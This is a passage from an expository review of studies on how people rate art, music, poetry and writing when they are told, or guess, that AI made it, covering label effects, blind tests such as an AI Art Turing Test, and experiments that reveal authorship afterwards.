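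The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label said "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so readers may have been deferring to a published author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain "human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels and got the same pattern, but only with the AI models. For people, Raj's anonymous participant is better evidence, because that participant had no reputation for readers to defer to.

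### Why electronic music gets off lightly

Studies of music give the clearest sign that the label effect depends on what kind of work people think they are judging. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how listeners respond to AI music. In one, 120 people heard identical recordings of classical piano, and liked them less and found them less engaging when they thought an AI piano was playing. Another set of five experiments used electronic and classical excerpts, all by human composers. The bias against supposed AI composers was clearer for classical or human-sounding music, and weak or absent in some tests with electronic music.

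A third study found no general penalty for the AI label. Its 64 participants heard eight AI-made pop songs with randomly assigned labels. They reported more positive emotion when songs were labelled as AI-made, and most of their other ratings did not differ. The study was small and covered one genre and one song generator, so it is too limited to show that pop fans do not mind AI-made music.

Still, the pattern makes sense. People who listen to electronic music already expect machines to make the sounds, so an AI label changes their idea of how a track was made less than it would for a piano sonata, which they imagine someone playing by hand. If that is right, the label should also have a smaller effect on pictures that people already associate with software, such as abstract computer graphics, than on oil portraits.

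### Who marks AI work down

An average fall of a few tenths of a point could mean that everyone minds the AI label a little or that a few people mind it a lot. Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, ran four experiments with 1,708 people and found evidence that people differ in how much they mind. Participants thought a work was less creative when it carried an AI label, and then felt less awe at it. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), the whole difference in the third experiment came from participants who scored high on a measure of the belief that creativity is uniquely human, and the others showed no bias. He and Sun describe a similar result in music, where the label effect was stronger among listeners who held this belief.

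Someone who thinks only people can be creative will rate a work as less creative when told that no person made it. For a critic who says that art needs a human author, the low score follows from that stated view and does not reveal a hidden prejudice. The experiments measured the belief without changing it, so they cannot rule out that a general dislike of AI causes both the belief and the low scores.

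General attitudes to AI seem to matter less. In the second study in *Humans versus AI*, the label affected liking slightly less among people with a more positive attitude to AI, but Horton and colleagues found the bias regardless of how people felt about AI. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by demographic group or by familiarity with AI tools.

The evidence on age is contradictory. De Rooij found a weaker bias among younger participants and sees a possible generational shift. But in the Pew survey, people under 30 were much more likely than those over 65 to say they would like a painting less if they learned AI had made it. *Humans versus AI* found no relationship with age, and the Notre Dame students, whose average age was 19, showed one of the bigger gaps. Pew asked people to predict their reactions, while the experiments collected ratings. This could explain some of the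 conflict, since young people may disapprove more of AI art in principle and still enjoy it in practice. Opinion among the young may also have hardened since September 2024, when de Rooij's search ended. Until somebody tests a large sample of all ages with the same pictures, the experiments give little reason to expect AI art to become more accepted as older people die.

### What the label changes

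One explanation for the label effect is effort. Horton's participants guessed that a painting took 36 hours to make when it had a human label and 18 when it had an AI label. *Humans versus AI* describes an earlier study by Chamberlain and colleagues in which people were less negative about computer-made art after watching a robot physically produce it. In the paper's own second study, 148 viewers also rated how much effort each picture seemed to have taken. The human label went with greater liking only for pictures they gave the top effort score. For the rest, the AI label went with slightly greater liking after the researchers allowed for other ratings such as emotion.

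Raj and colleagues favour a different explanation, that readers find AI writing inauthentic. In every experiment where they measured authenticity, it accounted statistically for the penalty. Readers who thought a story equally authentic rated it about equally, whichever label it carried. But readers may mean little more by "inauthentic" than "not written by a person". The researchers also never varied authenticity separately from the label, so readers could just as well have disliked the story first and called it inauthentic afterwards.

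Wang and colleagues studied when the bias arises by dividing 126 students into two groups. One group saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, then gave a quick first impression. The other group had at least five seconds with each painting and was told to think about its meaning.

| | Human label | AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 5.39 | 5.27 | 0.112 |
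| Time to reflect | 5.24 | 4.79 | 0.452 |

The gap was about four times as large among students who had time to reflect. Wang and colleagues infer that people do not recoil from AI pictures on sight, but look for a meaning, assume that nobody intended one, and give up. In a third experiment they added descriptions of about 30 words to the paintings, suggesting a mood or a possible meaning without mentioning a maker. The gap shrank, mainly because people found the AI-labelled paintings more interesting. (GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the descriptions.)

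The instructions may have contributed to this result, because the second group was told to consider the painting's "intended creative meaning". That is an awkward request when the picture has just been labelled as AI-made, and it is likely to lower the score. A fairer test would give people more time without telling them what to look for.

An AI label could also lower scores by making people inspect a picture for mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tracked their students' eyes for ten seconds per picture and found no sign of this. Both groups moved their eyes at the same pace, spread their attention about equally widely and blinked about as often. One unplanned analysis suggested that students looked at faces for longer when they thought a person had painted them. If that holds up, people may look for somebody to respond to in a picture they think a person made. But overall the two groups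 looked at the pictures in much the same way and still rated them differently, which suggests that the AI label did not lower scores in this study by making students look for flaws.

### Whether the AI label subtracts or the human label adds

If the same picture scores lower when labeled "made by AI" than when labeled "made by a person", the AI label may have lowered the score, the human label may have raised it, or both. To tell these effects apart, researchers need a third group that sees no label.

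In Horton's second experiment, AI-labelled pictures scored lower on skill and expense than unlabelled ones, so the AI label did lower these ratings. The experiment had no group with human labels, so it cannot show whether a human label would have raised them.

At the time, labelling a picture as human-made probably would have added little, because people already leaned towards assuming a human maker. In a pilot study, Horton and colleagues had asked people to guess who made the same pictures, on a scale from one (definitely human) to six (definitely AI). The average guess was about 2.6 both for the pictures by people and for those by AI.

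But the answer depends on what people assume about unlabelled pictures, which can change even if their tastes don't. Suppose viewers give the harbour picture six points if they think a painter made it and five if they think an AI did. If nine in ten assume a painter, the unlabelled picture averages 5.9, so the AI label subtracts 0.9 points and the human label adds only 0.1. If viewers later become more suspicious and half of them assume AI, the unlabelled picture averages 5.5, and each label shifts the score by half a point. The gap between the two labels is one point in both cases.

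Horton ran that experiment in 2018, when few people suspected that a painting was made by AI. Now commenters accuse artists like Revoy of using AI for comics drawn by hand. These artists have more to gain from a believable human label than artists did in 2018, even if viewers mind AI no more than they did then.

A painting labelled as human-made can also seem more creative when people see it after one labelled as AI-made. In Horton's fourth experiment, 789 people rated two paintings in a row. The second painting scored 4.62 for creativity when both had human labels. The same painting, still with its human label, scored 4.85 when the first had an AI label. A further experiment with a representative sample of 709 Americans found a similar rise, from 4.95 to 5.14. People's estimates of the price did not rise reliably in either experiment, so artists who exhibit next to AI work may gain respect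 without earning more money.

Because of this contrast effect, experiments that show both labels together probably exaggerate the effect of the AI label alone. Wang's first experiment showed paintings in pairs, one with each label, so some of its 0.42-point gap may come from the human-labelled painting looking better beside an AI-labelled one.

### Whether a lower score changes what people do

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers who rate a story lower also give up less to read it. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants first read a note about Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the other half still believed that Brown had.

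The researchers interrupted the story just as the professor began replying to a student. They asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text to read it. The computer then drew a price at random, and anyone whose offer was at least that high read the ending and paid the drawn price. Readers therefore had no reason to bid less than the ending was worth to them.

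Readers who knew the story was AI-generated rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But they offered almost as much money for its ending, with a difference of 0.2 cents on an average of about 18, and almost as much work. They also spent only about 2% less time reading. Over a third of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. This group rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but even they did not offer noticeably less for its ending.

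One of Raj's experiments also let people give up ten cents of real money to read another sample. The label didn't affect their willingness to pay either, but it had no clear effect on the basic rating in that experiment, so there was little dislike for people to act on.

Abel and Johnson's result suggests that a low score shouldn't be read as a refusal. But their test gave readers little reason to refuse. Readers made their offers halfway through a story, when they wanted to know what happened, and plenty of people finish a thriller they think is badly written. The offers were also private and only a few cents, so people who buy human work partly to support writers, or to be seen doing so, had little chance to do either.

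A more basic limit of nearly all label experiments is that the researcher chooses what people look at. A participant can rate a picture one out of seven, but she cannot scroll past it, leave the gallery or cancel a subscription. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their results may not apply to the decision to start reading. Someone who never opens a book by an AI would still have read the first half of this story, because she had signed up for a study of creative writing and was being paid $2.50.

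## Blind tests, where viewers are told nothing

AI-made work often does well when viewers see no label, and the best-known example is Scott Alexander's 2024 test.

### The AI Art Turing Test

The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. Alexander planned to use forty pictures, five by people and five by AI in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. Readers then sent him so many good AI pictures that he used fifty, 26 of them AI-made. The 24 by people ranged from a fifteenth-century Italian saint to fan art of the game Warhammer.

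He wanted people to judge by subtle differences in style and quality, so he left out pictures whose origin would be obvious. He rejected AI submissions with garbled writing or misshapen hands. He also avoided human works with legible text or with tangled poses like those in wrestling, because AI generators mostly could not draw such poses at the time.

The median reader got 30 of the 50 pictures right, or 60%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in ten, so a score of 60% is only weak evidence that any one reader could tell AI pictures from human ones. But a median of 60% across 11,000 people can't be luck, so as a group they could tell the two kinds apart, though only weakly. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers in October 2026 and found that readers called the human pictures human 63% of the time and the AI pictures human 42% of the time.

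Many of the mistakes came from judging by style, which Alexander had warned readers not to do. He calculated that, given an even mix of human and AI pictures, they would have attributed 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures to humans but only 31% of the digital ones. The temple in Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, from 1827, has the letters "OMHP" on it, which spell "Homer" in Greek but look like gibberish in English. Sixty percent of readers thought the painting was by AI.

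Some groups did better than others. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who hated AI art averaged 64%, professional artists 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which is almost impossible by luck. So critics who say they can see something wrong with AI pictures are partly right, but even the artists among them misjudged nearly one picture in three on average.

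After judging all the pictures, readers named a favourite. The winner, with 642 votes, was an AI-made picture of a riverside café in an Impressionist style. An untitled skull by Jean-Michel Basquiat, a version of which sold for $110 million in 2017, got 159. Six of the ten most popular pictures were AI-made. Most of the Impressionist-style pictures in the test were by AI, so Alexander checked whether a love of Impressionism explained the result. Without those pictures, the top two were human works and four of the top ten were AI-made.

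AI art did less well in the total vote than in the top ten. About 56% of readers chose an AI-made favourite, only slightly more than AI's 52% share of the pictures. Alexander likewise wrote that most people "slightly preferred" AI art.

### What people who loathed AI art chose

Alexander's most quoted claim is that the 1,278 readers who gave AI art the lowest score "still preferred AI paintings to humans" when they didn't know which were which. He based this on the group's most popular favourites, which don't show how many people chose AI art overall. If votes for AI art cluster on a few pictures and votes for human art spread over many, AI pictures can take the top places even when most people choose human work.

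Chen and colleagues looked at the 1,106 people who said they loathed AI art, named a favourite picture and judged who had made it. It is striking that 47% of them chose an AI-made picture, though this was slightly fewer than the 52% expected from random picks. As a group they leaned a little towards human work without knowing which it was, so Alexander's claim is wrong as he put it.

Of the whole group, 47% picked an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those people had judged that a person made it. Chen and colleagues therefore report that about 37% of the group liked an AI picture best while believing it was human. They don't report the share who took their AI-made favourite for AI and chose it anyway, but it can be calculated from their numbers as about 9% (0.47 × 0.20). Among the people most positive about AI art, the same calculation gives about 26% (0.60 × 0.44).

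| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Chose one and thought a person made it | Chose one and thought AI made it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 37% | 9% |
| 2 | 53% | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 34% | 26% |

(Some rows do not quite add up because of rounding.)

The share of people who unknowingly chose an AI picture was about the same at every level of opinion. The share who chose an AI picture that they thought was AI-made was nearly three times as high in the most positive group as in the most negative. People with a low opinion of AI art were therefore less likely to favour pictures they thought were AI-made, as one would expect, but that opinion could hardly put them off pictures they thought were human work.

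The 9% are much closer to informed acceptance than the 37%, because they had AI in mind when they chose. Marta would be in the 37% if she had taken the test and picked the harbour as her favourite, believing a painter made it. She would be in the 9% only if she had marked it as AI and still picked it.

For this purpose, what people believed about a picture matters more than who made it. Someone who mistakes a human painting for AI work and still likes it best has shown the same willingness as someone who correctly identifies their favourite as AI-made. Counting both, 12% of the most negative group chose a favourite they thought was AI-made, compared with 36% of the most positive.

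But guessing that a picture is AI-made is different from knowing it. The form offered only two answers, so a reader who thought a picture was 51% likely to be AI-made had to give the same answer as one who was certain. For six of the pictures, readers also rated their confidence on a scale from 50 to 100. Those who thought their favourite was AI-made were no more confident than other readers judging the same picture, while those who thought it was human-made were nearly five points more confident. Some of the 9% may have half hoped that they had guessed wrong when they chose their favourite.

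The 9% could also understate tolerance. Each reader could name only one favourite out of fifty, so someone might like a dozen pictures that she takes for AI work without putting any of them first. Naming a favourite in an online quiz also involves no commitment, so it doesn't show who would buy such a picture or want it to win a prize.

Another problem with treating these readers as AI haters fooled by the test is that Alexander asked for their opinion of AI art, on artistic merit only, after they had judged whether a person or AI made each of fifty pictures. A reader who attributed the pictures she liked to people and the ones she disliked to AI would have thought AI did badly. Her low opinion could then be partly a result of her wrong guesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that opinions could influence guesses or guesses could influence opinions.

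### Why people credit their favourites to a person

Readers of all opinions, not only the critics, tended to credit people with the AI pictures they loved. They judged their own favourite to be human 77% of the time, while other readers judged those same pictures to be human only 55% of the time. Among people who chose the riverside café, 88% thought a person had painted it, compared with 67% of everyone else. Even with the ruined gateway, which the artist Ilzo criticised in detail, 22% of the people who liked it best thought it was human, compared with 9% of the others.

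Part of such a gap could come from readers who say "human" more often than others about everything. Chen and colleagues allow for this, and for how human each picture looks to people in general, with a simple model:

judged human = *b* × favourite + reader's tendency + picture's tendency + error

Here "favourite" is one if the picture is that reader's favourite and zero if it isn't, so *b* measures how much more often people call a picture human when they like it best. The estimate was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human ones (22.4), and it was positive for all fifty pictures.

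Chen and colleagues discuss four possible explanations. One is that believing a person made a picture makes people like it more, just as labelling it human-made does. This effect should be strongest among people who care about human authorship, and the gap was larger among those most negative about AI art (24.8 points) than among those most positive (16.6). Readers also named their favourite last, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already marked as human.

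Liking a picture could also lead people to believe a human made it. Someone who is moved by the café may reason that a machine couldn't have moved her, so a person must have painted it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It would explain why the gap is still large among people who think highly of AI art, and some readers gave this kind of reason when asked to explain their answers. One wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". When an explanation mentioned something like beauty, soul or meaning, the answer was "human" 80% of the time, compared with 22% when it called the picture something like generic or soulless. But fewer than one explanation in fifty included such praise, so these figures don't show how most people reasoned.

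The gap was only 7.4 points among the 63 readers who described AI art as their job or greatest passion, though with so few people the true figure could be quite different. They know what generators can do, so they have less reason to take a lovely picture as a sign that a person made it.

Third, something in the picture, such as an impression that someone composed it deliberately, may make people both like it and think a human made it. Recognising famous paintings can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was as large among readers who had never seen any of the pictures. Finally, people may want their answers to agree. A reader who has called the café picture human-made may feel more comfortable naming it as her favourite, and the same could happen in reverse. In an earlier study by Chamberlain and colleagues, 65 people rated pictures and guessed whether a computer had made them, and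 the order of the two tasks made no difference. That result fits a wish for consistency, but also the other explanations.

An experiment could help show whether viewers treat their pleasure in a picture as evidence that a human made it, or whether believing a human made it produces the pleasure. Viewers would hear pleasant music while looking at pictures, and researchers would remind half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If viewers treat their pleasure as evidence, those reminded should rely on it less, which should weaken the link between liking and belief. If the belief produces the pleasure, the reminder should change little.

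The answer affects how much evidence of acceptance a blind rating provides. If believing in a human maker raises people's enjoyment, then Marta's six out of seven was partly due to the painter she imagined, and would fall once she learned the truth. If she instead assumed there was a painter because she enjoyed the picture, her rating came from the picture alone. Both are probably true to some extent, and Alexander's data can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

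### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

A 2024 poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery included both blind ratings and labels. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the first part, in which 1,634 Americans each read five poems by one of ten poets and five imitations by ChatGPT. They did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. The five poems they were least likely to call human were all by real poets.

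In the second part, 696 other people rated ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* ("Artificial intelligence: AI-generated poems are preferred to poems written by humans"), the researchers randomly divided the readers into three groups. They told one group that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and the third nothing. All three groups read the same mixture, so each label was false for half of the poems.

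Readers who were told nothing about the authors rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 out of seven for quality and the human poems 4.18, a difference of 1.12 points. In the other two groups, poems labelled with a poet's name scored 0.81 points higher than the same poems labelled as AI.

Subtracting 0.81 from 1.12 gives a rough estimate of what would happen if every poem carried a true label: readers would still prefer the AI poems, but only by about 0.3 points. This assumes that labels affect both kinds of poem equally. Nature Asia reports that the AI label lowered ratings whether a person or an AI had written the poem, which supports the assumption about the direction of the effect but not its size. A direct test would compare ratings of AI poems labeled "AI" with ratings of human poems labeled with a poet's name. Porter and Machery have made their data public, so anyone can do this.

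The subtraction may also be too favorable to AI, because each reader in the experiment saw only one kind of label. The label experiments on pictures found that the gap can widen when people see both labels side by side, as they would in an anthology of AI and human poems.

After rating each poem, the blind group also guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. Chen and colleagues found that readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-made, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. This difference is close to the effect of telling readers who wrote the poem.

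These guesses explain very little of the AI poems' lead. Readers thought 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems were written by people. If believing in a human author really adds 0.89 points to a poem's score, that difference of six percentage points accounts for only about 0.05 of the 1.12-point lead. On the same assumption, mistaken guesses added about half a point to the AI poems' score of 5.30. If every reader had known the poems were by AI, they would have scored about 4.8, which is still well above the midpoint of the scale.

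ChatGPT's poems seem to have done better because they were easier to read. In the first experiment, people explaining their guesses said 144 times that a human poem "doesn't make sense", or something close to it, and said this of AI poems 29 times. Porter and Machery think readers mistook the human poems' difficulty for a machine's incoherence. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* quotes Porter's example that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her expected rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's imitations of her never did.

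The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all the poems. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he writes that the fifty AI poems contain hardly one original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase. Some of the few good lines were not ChatGPT's own. One "imitation" of Chaucer was just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing.

Davis also shows that the AI poems are easy to recognise for anyone who knows what to look for. He attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet or a single couplet, or if it has four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. He expects readers would have done very well if the researchers had first shown them five examples of each kind. Readers who learned to spot the pattern might also tire of it, as many people have tired of the DALL-E style in pictures.

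Davis doesn't think readers were foolish to enjoy a cheerful, shallow poem more than a difficult one. Most of them seldom read poetry, and the researchers had chosen rather difficult poets. He suspects readers would have liked Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more.

Difficult poems did badly in blind tests long before ChatGPT. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Some praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while many were unmoved by a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. One student reported "no other reaction except disgust". As Irvin argued about forgeries, readers are patient with difficult work partly because they trust its maker. A blind test removes the name that would have persuaded readers to give Donne a second reading, so it favours work that pleases immediately.

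### Whether the contests were fair

Max Read, who dismisses AI pictures as kitsch, made a similar complaint about Alexander's test. He called the winning café picture "art for a dentist's office" and said it had none of the ambiguity and tension of van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*, which it resembles.

That may be a fair judgement of the café, but people still liked it, and Read says he doesn't dispute Alexander's finding. He objects to using popularity to decide what is good. He thinks that people who replace judgement with revealed preference will end up like a language model, always choosing the safest and least surprising option. This is a reason not to treat a favourite as proof of quality, but it doesn't show that the people who chose it were mistaken about what they enjoyed.

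Read's complaint about reproductions is a more serious problem for the comparison. Readers saw all the pictures as image files on a screen. A picture from a generator loses nothing that way, but most of the human works were photographs of physical paintings. *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which hangs in the Louvre, is about 12 feet high and 16 feet wide. Read says the test measured how well AI can imitate a compressed reproduction of a painting. The result is therefore evidence about acceptance only for pictures on screens, which is where most people come across AI pictures. It doesn't show that a visitor to the Louvre would choose the café picture over the Ingres.

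Read's charge that Alexander rigged the selection covers the human pictures too, since Alexander chose ones that could pass for AI. The selection matters a great deal for estimating how often people can spot AI art online, where, as Alexander acknowledged, many AI pictures have obvious errors. It matters less for whether critics can like an AI picture, because a few good examples are enough to answer that.

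Neither the pictures nor the participants were representative. Alexander tried to pick the best AI submissions, but he also picked prestigious, long-admired human works, so the AI pictures faced strong competition. The participants were readers of one blog who volunteered for a long quiz about AI, and 43% of them had a positive opinion of AI art.

In a smaller study, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) showed 201 British adults twenty pictures made with Midjourney and twenty made by people. Participants gave the AI pictures 59.2 out of 100 for liking and the human ones 47.3. But the researchers had repeated their prompts until they got AI pictures of acceptable quality, while they took the human pictures from an image search without considering how good they looked. They then cropped the human pictures to squares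 and added visual noise to reduce the difference in sharpness between the two sets. They warn that the comparison is unfair and doesn't show that people generally prefer AI art.

Participants also rated each picture from 0, "most likely human", to 100, "most likely AI", without being told the answer. They couldn't tell AI pictures from human ones. The AI pictures averaged 41.7 and the human ones 43.3, so people leaned towards a human maker for both. But the more strongly they suspected AI, the less they liked the picture, regardless of who had made it. The same people preferred the AI pictures and also preferred pictures they believed were made by humans.

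This study found a link between suspecting that AI made a picture and disliking it. Some participants may have liked a picture less because they suspected AI, and others may have suspected AI because they found the picture ugly. The study doesn't show what happens when people learn that AI made a picture, because no participant was told.

The link was stronger among people who see creativity as an important part of who they are, and among older participants. The age difference is consistent with de Rooij's finding that younger people are less biased, but not with the Pew survey, in which young adults expected to mind most.

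### Music, and how well people detect AI work since 2025

Pictures and poems from 2024 came from older generators, so people may since have become better or worse at telling AI work from human work. Earlier studies found them rather poor at it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which only 61% could tell real from AI-generated images of people, though the researchers had expected 85%. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries in which most participants were guessing whether people or machines had made images, recordings and texts.

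Later tests of music had similar results. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard an AI song and a human song and had to say which was which. The human songs came from independent artists on the music site Jamendo, so few listeners would have known them. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. This is a more believable measure of how well people can tell the two apart than Deezer's three-track test.

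Musical training doesn't seem to help much. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 university music students. Chang had composed six, a small AI model trained on his earlier songs had generated another six, and the last six were the model's work with Chang's revisions. The students could answer "human", "AI" or "collaboration", so a guesser would be right a third of the time. They correctly identified 45% of the human melodies but only 31% of the AI ones.

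Yet the students liked the human melodies best. On a seven-point scale, these averaged 4.25, the collaborations 4.01 and the AI melodies 3.82. So people can prefer human work in a blind test even when they are bad at identifying it. The students may have noticed that some melodies were weaker without connecting this to AI.

This result is the reverse of the one for poems, and the choice of material probably explains much of the difference. Chang's model learned from the tunes of only sixteen songs, so it was much weaker than a commercial song generator. Three experts had rated the melodies beforehand and found no clear difference in quality between the three sets, but with only six melodies in each set, they could easily have missed a real difference. An AI's average score in a blind test always depends on which AI and human works the researchers chose, and no one has yet chosen both from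 the works people actually come across.

Results can depend on what researchers ask about the same music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 152 people heard upbeat or calm pieces by people and by AI. They tended to find the human music better at producing the intended emotion, but to prefer the AI music. The study also tested the effect of labels, so it wasn't purely a blind test.

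Chang and Jing's students also liked melodies less when they thought AI had made them. They rated these melodies 0.81 points lower than ones they credited to a person, after the researchers allowed for who had really composed each melody and how confident the students were. The link remained among the six AI melodies alone, so it can't come just from students hearing a real difference between human and AI work. Students who mistook an AI melody for one of Chang's tended to enjoy it more than those who guessed right.

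## Experiments that reveal the origin afterwards

Reveal experiments extend blind tests by telling viewers who made the work and then having them score it again. Marta's second score for the harbour picture would measure the liking part of informed acceptance, and the difference between it and the six she gave blind would show how much learning the picture's origin lowered her score.

Other methods address the question less directly. Label experiments compare different people, so they can show that an AI label lowers ratings by half a point on average, but they can't identify anyone who changed their mind. Survey respondents only imagine learning a work's origin. In Alexander's test, the 9% of the harshest critics who chose a favourite they took for AI work were only guessing at its origin.

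People also learn that art is AI-generated outside experiments. In *Who Is Kasia?*, Machajewski (2026) describes how YouTube played him "Sultans of Swing" sung in Polish, his first language. He assumed he was hearing a live band and kept listening. Then he read the channel's description, which calls the singer's partner an AI that generates the music, and began to doubt that the singer existed either. His first reaction was the word "slop", but he then thought that the song was still impressive and that he still wanted to hear it. A poll taken at his first reaction would have counted him as rejecting the song, even though a streaming service would have recorded him as a satisfied listener.

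### What people do with the news

Alexandru Popescu and colleagues tested this with pictures in *From code to canvas* (2026). As Chen and colleagues report, people who had rated an image without knowing its author rated it lower after learning that AI had made it. The label experiments found an effect in the same direction, but here the people who lowered their ratings had first judged the picture without a label. As in those experiments, a lower average could come from a few people who turned against the picture completely while the rest still liked it.

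Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, applied the before-and-after method to writing. Their 261 Japanese participants each read four texts from a set that included a thank-you letter, an encyclopedia entry, a passage from a novel and a prose poem. For each text, they rated the supposed author on qualities such as trustworthiness and likability. They then learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, saw the relevant sentences highlighted, and answered the same questions again.

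Ratings generally fell after participants learned that AI was involved, most of all for social and personal writing. They said that the text now seemed less sincere, that the author had made less effort, or that AI had no place in that kind of message. These reactions make sense for a thank-you letter, which is worth little if nobody felt thankful, but a novel does not depend in the same way on its author meaning every sentence.

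However, these participants were judging a person who had used AI, and someone can think less of an author while enjoying the text just as much. Marta might think whoever typed the prompt for the harbour picture was lazy and still keep the picture. The procedure also seems to have presented the texts one at a time. If so, only the first rating was properly blind, because by the second text participants would have expected a percentage.

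*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, by Kimaya Lecamwasam and Tishya Ray Chaudhuri, comes closest to counting the people who stood by their first opinion. Listeners compared two calm tracks and two upbeat ones. In each pair, the song generator Suno had made one track and a human producer had made the other from the same written brief. One group saw the labels swapped, with the AI tracks credited to a person and the human tracks credited to AI. At the end, the researchers told this group about the swap and asked for their reflections. Twenty-nine listeners kept their judgement, 17 changed it and four gave mixed answers.

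A majority did not change their minds, but not all of the 29 had accepted AI music. Some had preferred a human track despite its AI label, and learning that a person wrote it would give even a fierce opponent of AI no reason to reject it. This group had chosen the AI tracks 72% of the time for calm music and 50% for upbeat, so listeners with an AI favourite probably outnumbered the others. The listeners also only reflected on the news, without hearing the tracks again and making a new choice.

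Across the whole study, people who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI tracks two-thirds of the time. The researchers attributed this to mistaken beliefs about who had made the tracks. These people's reactions to learning which tracks were AI-generated would be more informative than the average listener's.

### Why a second score is hard to read

If Marta's six becomes a four after the reveal, she may have lost something she valued. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, found across six studies that people see art as more authentic when it seems to reveal its maker's experiences, emotions and intentions. If Marta enjoyed the harbour picture partly as a glimpse of how somebody saw the place, learning its origin takes that away, and her lower score honestly reflects how much she still likes the picture.

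A participant who learns afterwards that a picture was made by AI may also resent having been fooled. Andy Day, in his essay for Fstoppers, expects that many people who shared AI pictures of the northern lights would be embarrassed at having been taken in. Embarrassment can make people judge the picture more harshly. Because that reaction comes from a dislike of deception, a researcher could learn little from it about how the participant would treat a picture labelled as AI from the start.

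The wish to look consistent has the opposite effect. Marta may repeat her six to avoid seeming fickle or admitting that the maker matters to her. She can also probably guess what the study is about. Hearing the same question again right after "AI made this" suggests that the researcher expects a different answer, which a helpful participant will give and a stubborn one will withhold.

Scores can also fall for a statistical reason. People's highest scores partly reflect luck and mood, so if researchers return only to the pictures that received them, the second scores will tend to be lower even when nobody has learned anything new. A study therefore needs some people who rate a picture twice without being told its origin. Some of Nakano and colleagues' participants learned that AI had written 0% of a text, and they partly serve as this comparison group. But "0% AI" in effect labels the text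 as human-written, which may raise a score that would otherwise have stayed the same.

Researchers can separate most of these influences by adding groups. The most useful is a group that knows the picture's origin from the start, because nobody has fooled its members and they have no blind score to defend. The table below gives invented averages for four groups that each rate the harbour picture twice.

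| What the group knows (invented numbers) | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, that AI made it | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Nothing, having agreed to find out between the two scores | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| A false story about a painter, then the truth | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Nothing at any point | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Ratings fall by 0.1 among participants who never learn the origin, which is the effect of asking twice. Participants who knew the origin all along end up 0.7 below that group, and deception cannot explain the difference. Those who were lied to about the origin finish half a point lower than those who had agreed to learn it later. Both groups had already given a blind rating they might want to stay consistent with, so most of that half point is probably resentment, though the truth may also have disappointed the misled group more because they firmly believed in a human painter. A researcher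 who tested only the misled group would report a fall of 1.1 and attribute all of it to AI.

In the music study, listeners given correct labels chose the AI track 41% of the time for calm music and 37% for upbeat, compared with 72% and 50% in the group given false labels. The difference only just reached statistical significance. Resentment at being deceived cannot have put these listeners off the AI track, because nobody had lied to them. Their choices are also some evidence of informed acceptance, since about two in five were for music correctly labelled as AI. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not warned everybody that labels might be wrong.

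*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared 178 people who saw an AI label, a label calling the music a soundtrack, or no label. Average liking was practically the same with the AI label (2.87) as with no label (2.89), and higher with the soundtrack label (3.15). If similar listeners heard the music without a label and then rated it much lower after learning that AI made it, annoyance at the researchers would explain the drop better than dislike of AI. However, the listeners without a label may have already suspected AI, in which case the AI label added little information.

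### How much a viewer has to know

A reveal can include more than the fact that AI made the work. Ionela Bara and her colleagues ran three experiments, each with 100 participants, on what happens when people learn more. The questions made it plain that the art came from AI, so these experiments did not involve a reveal. The researchers varied what else participants knew.

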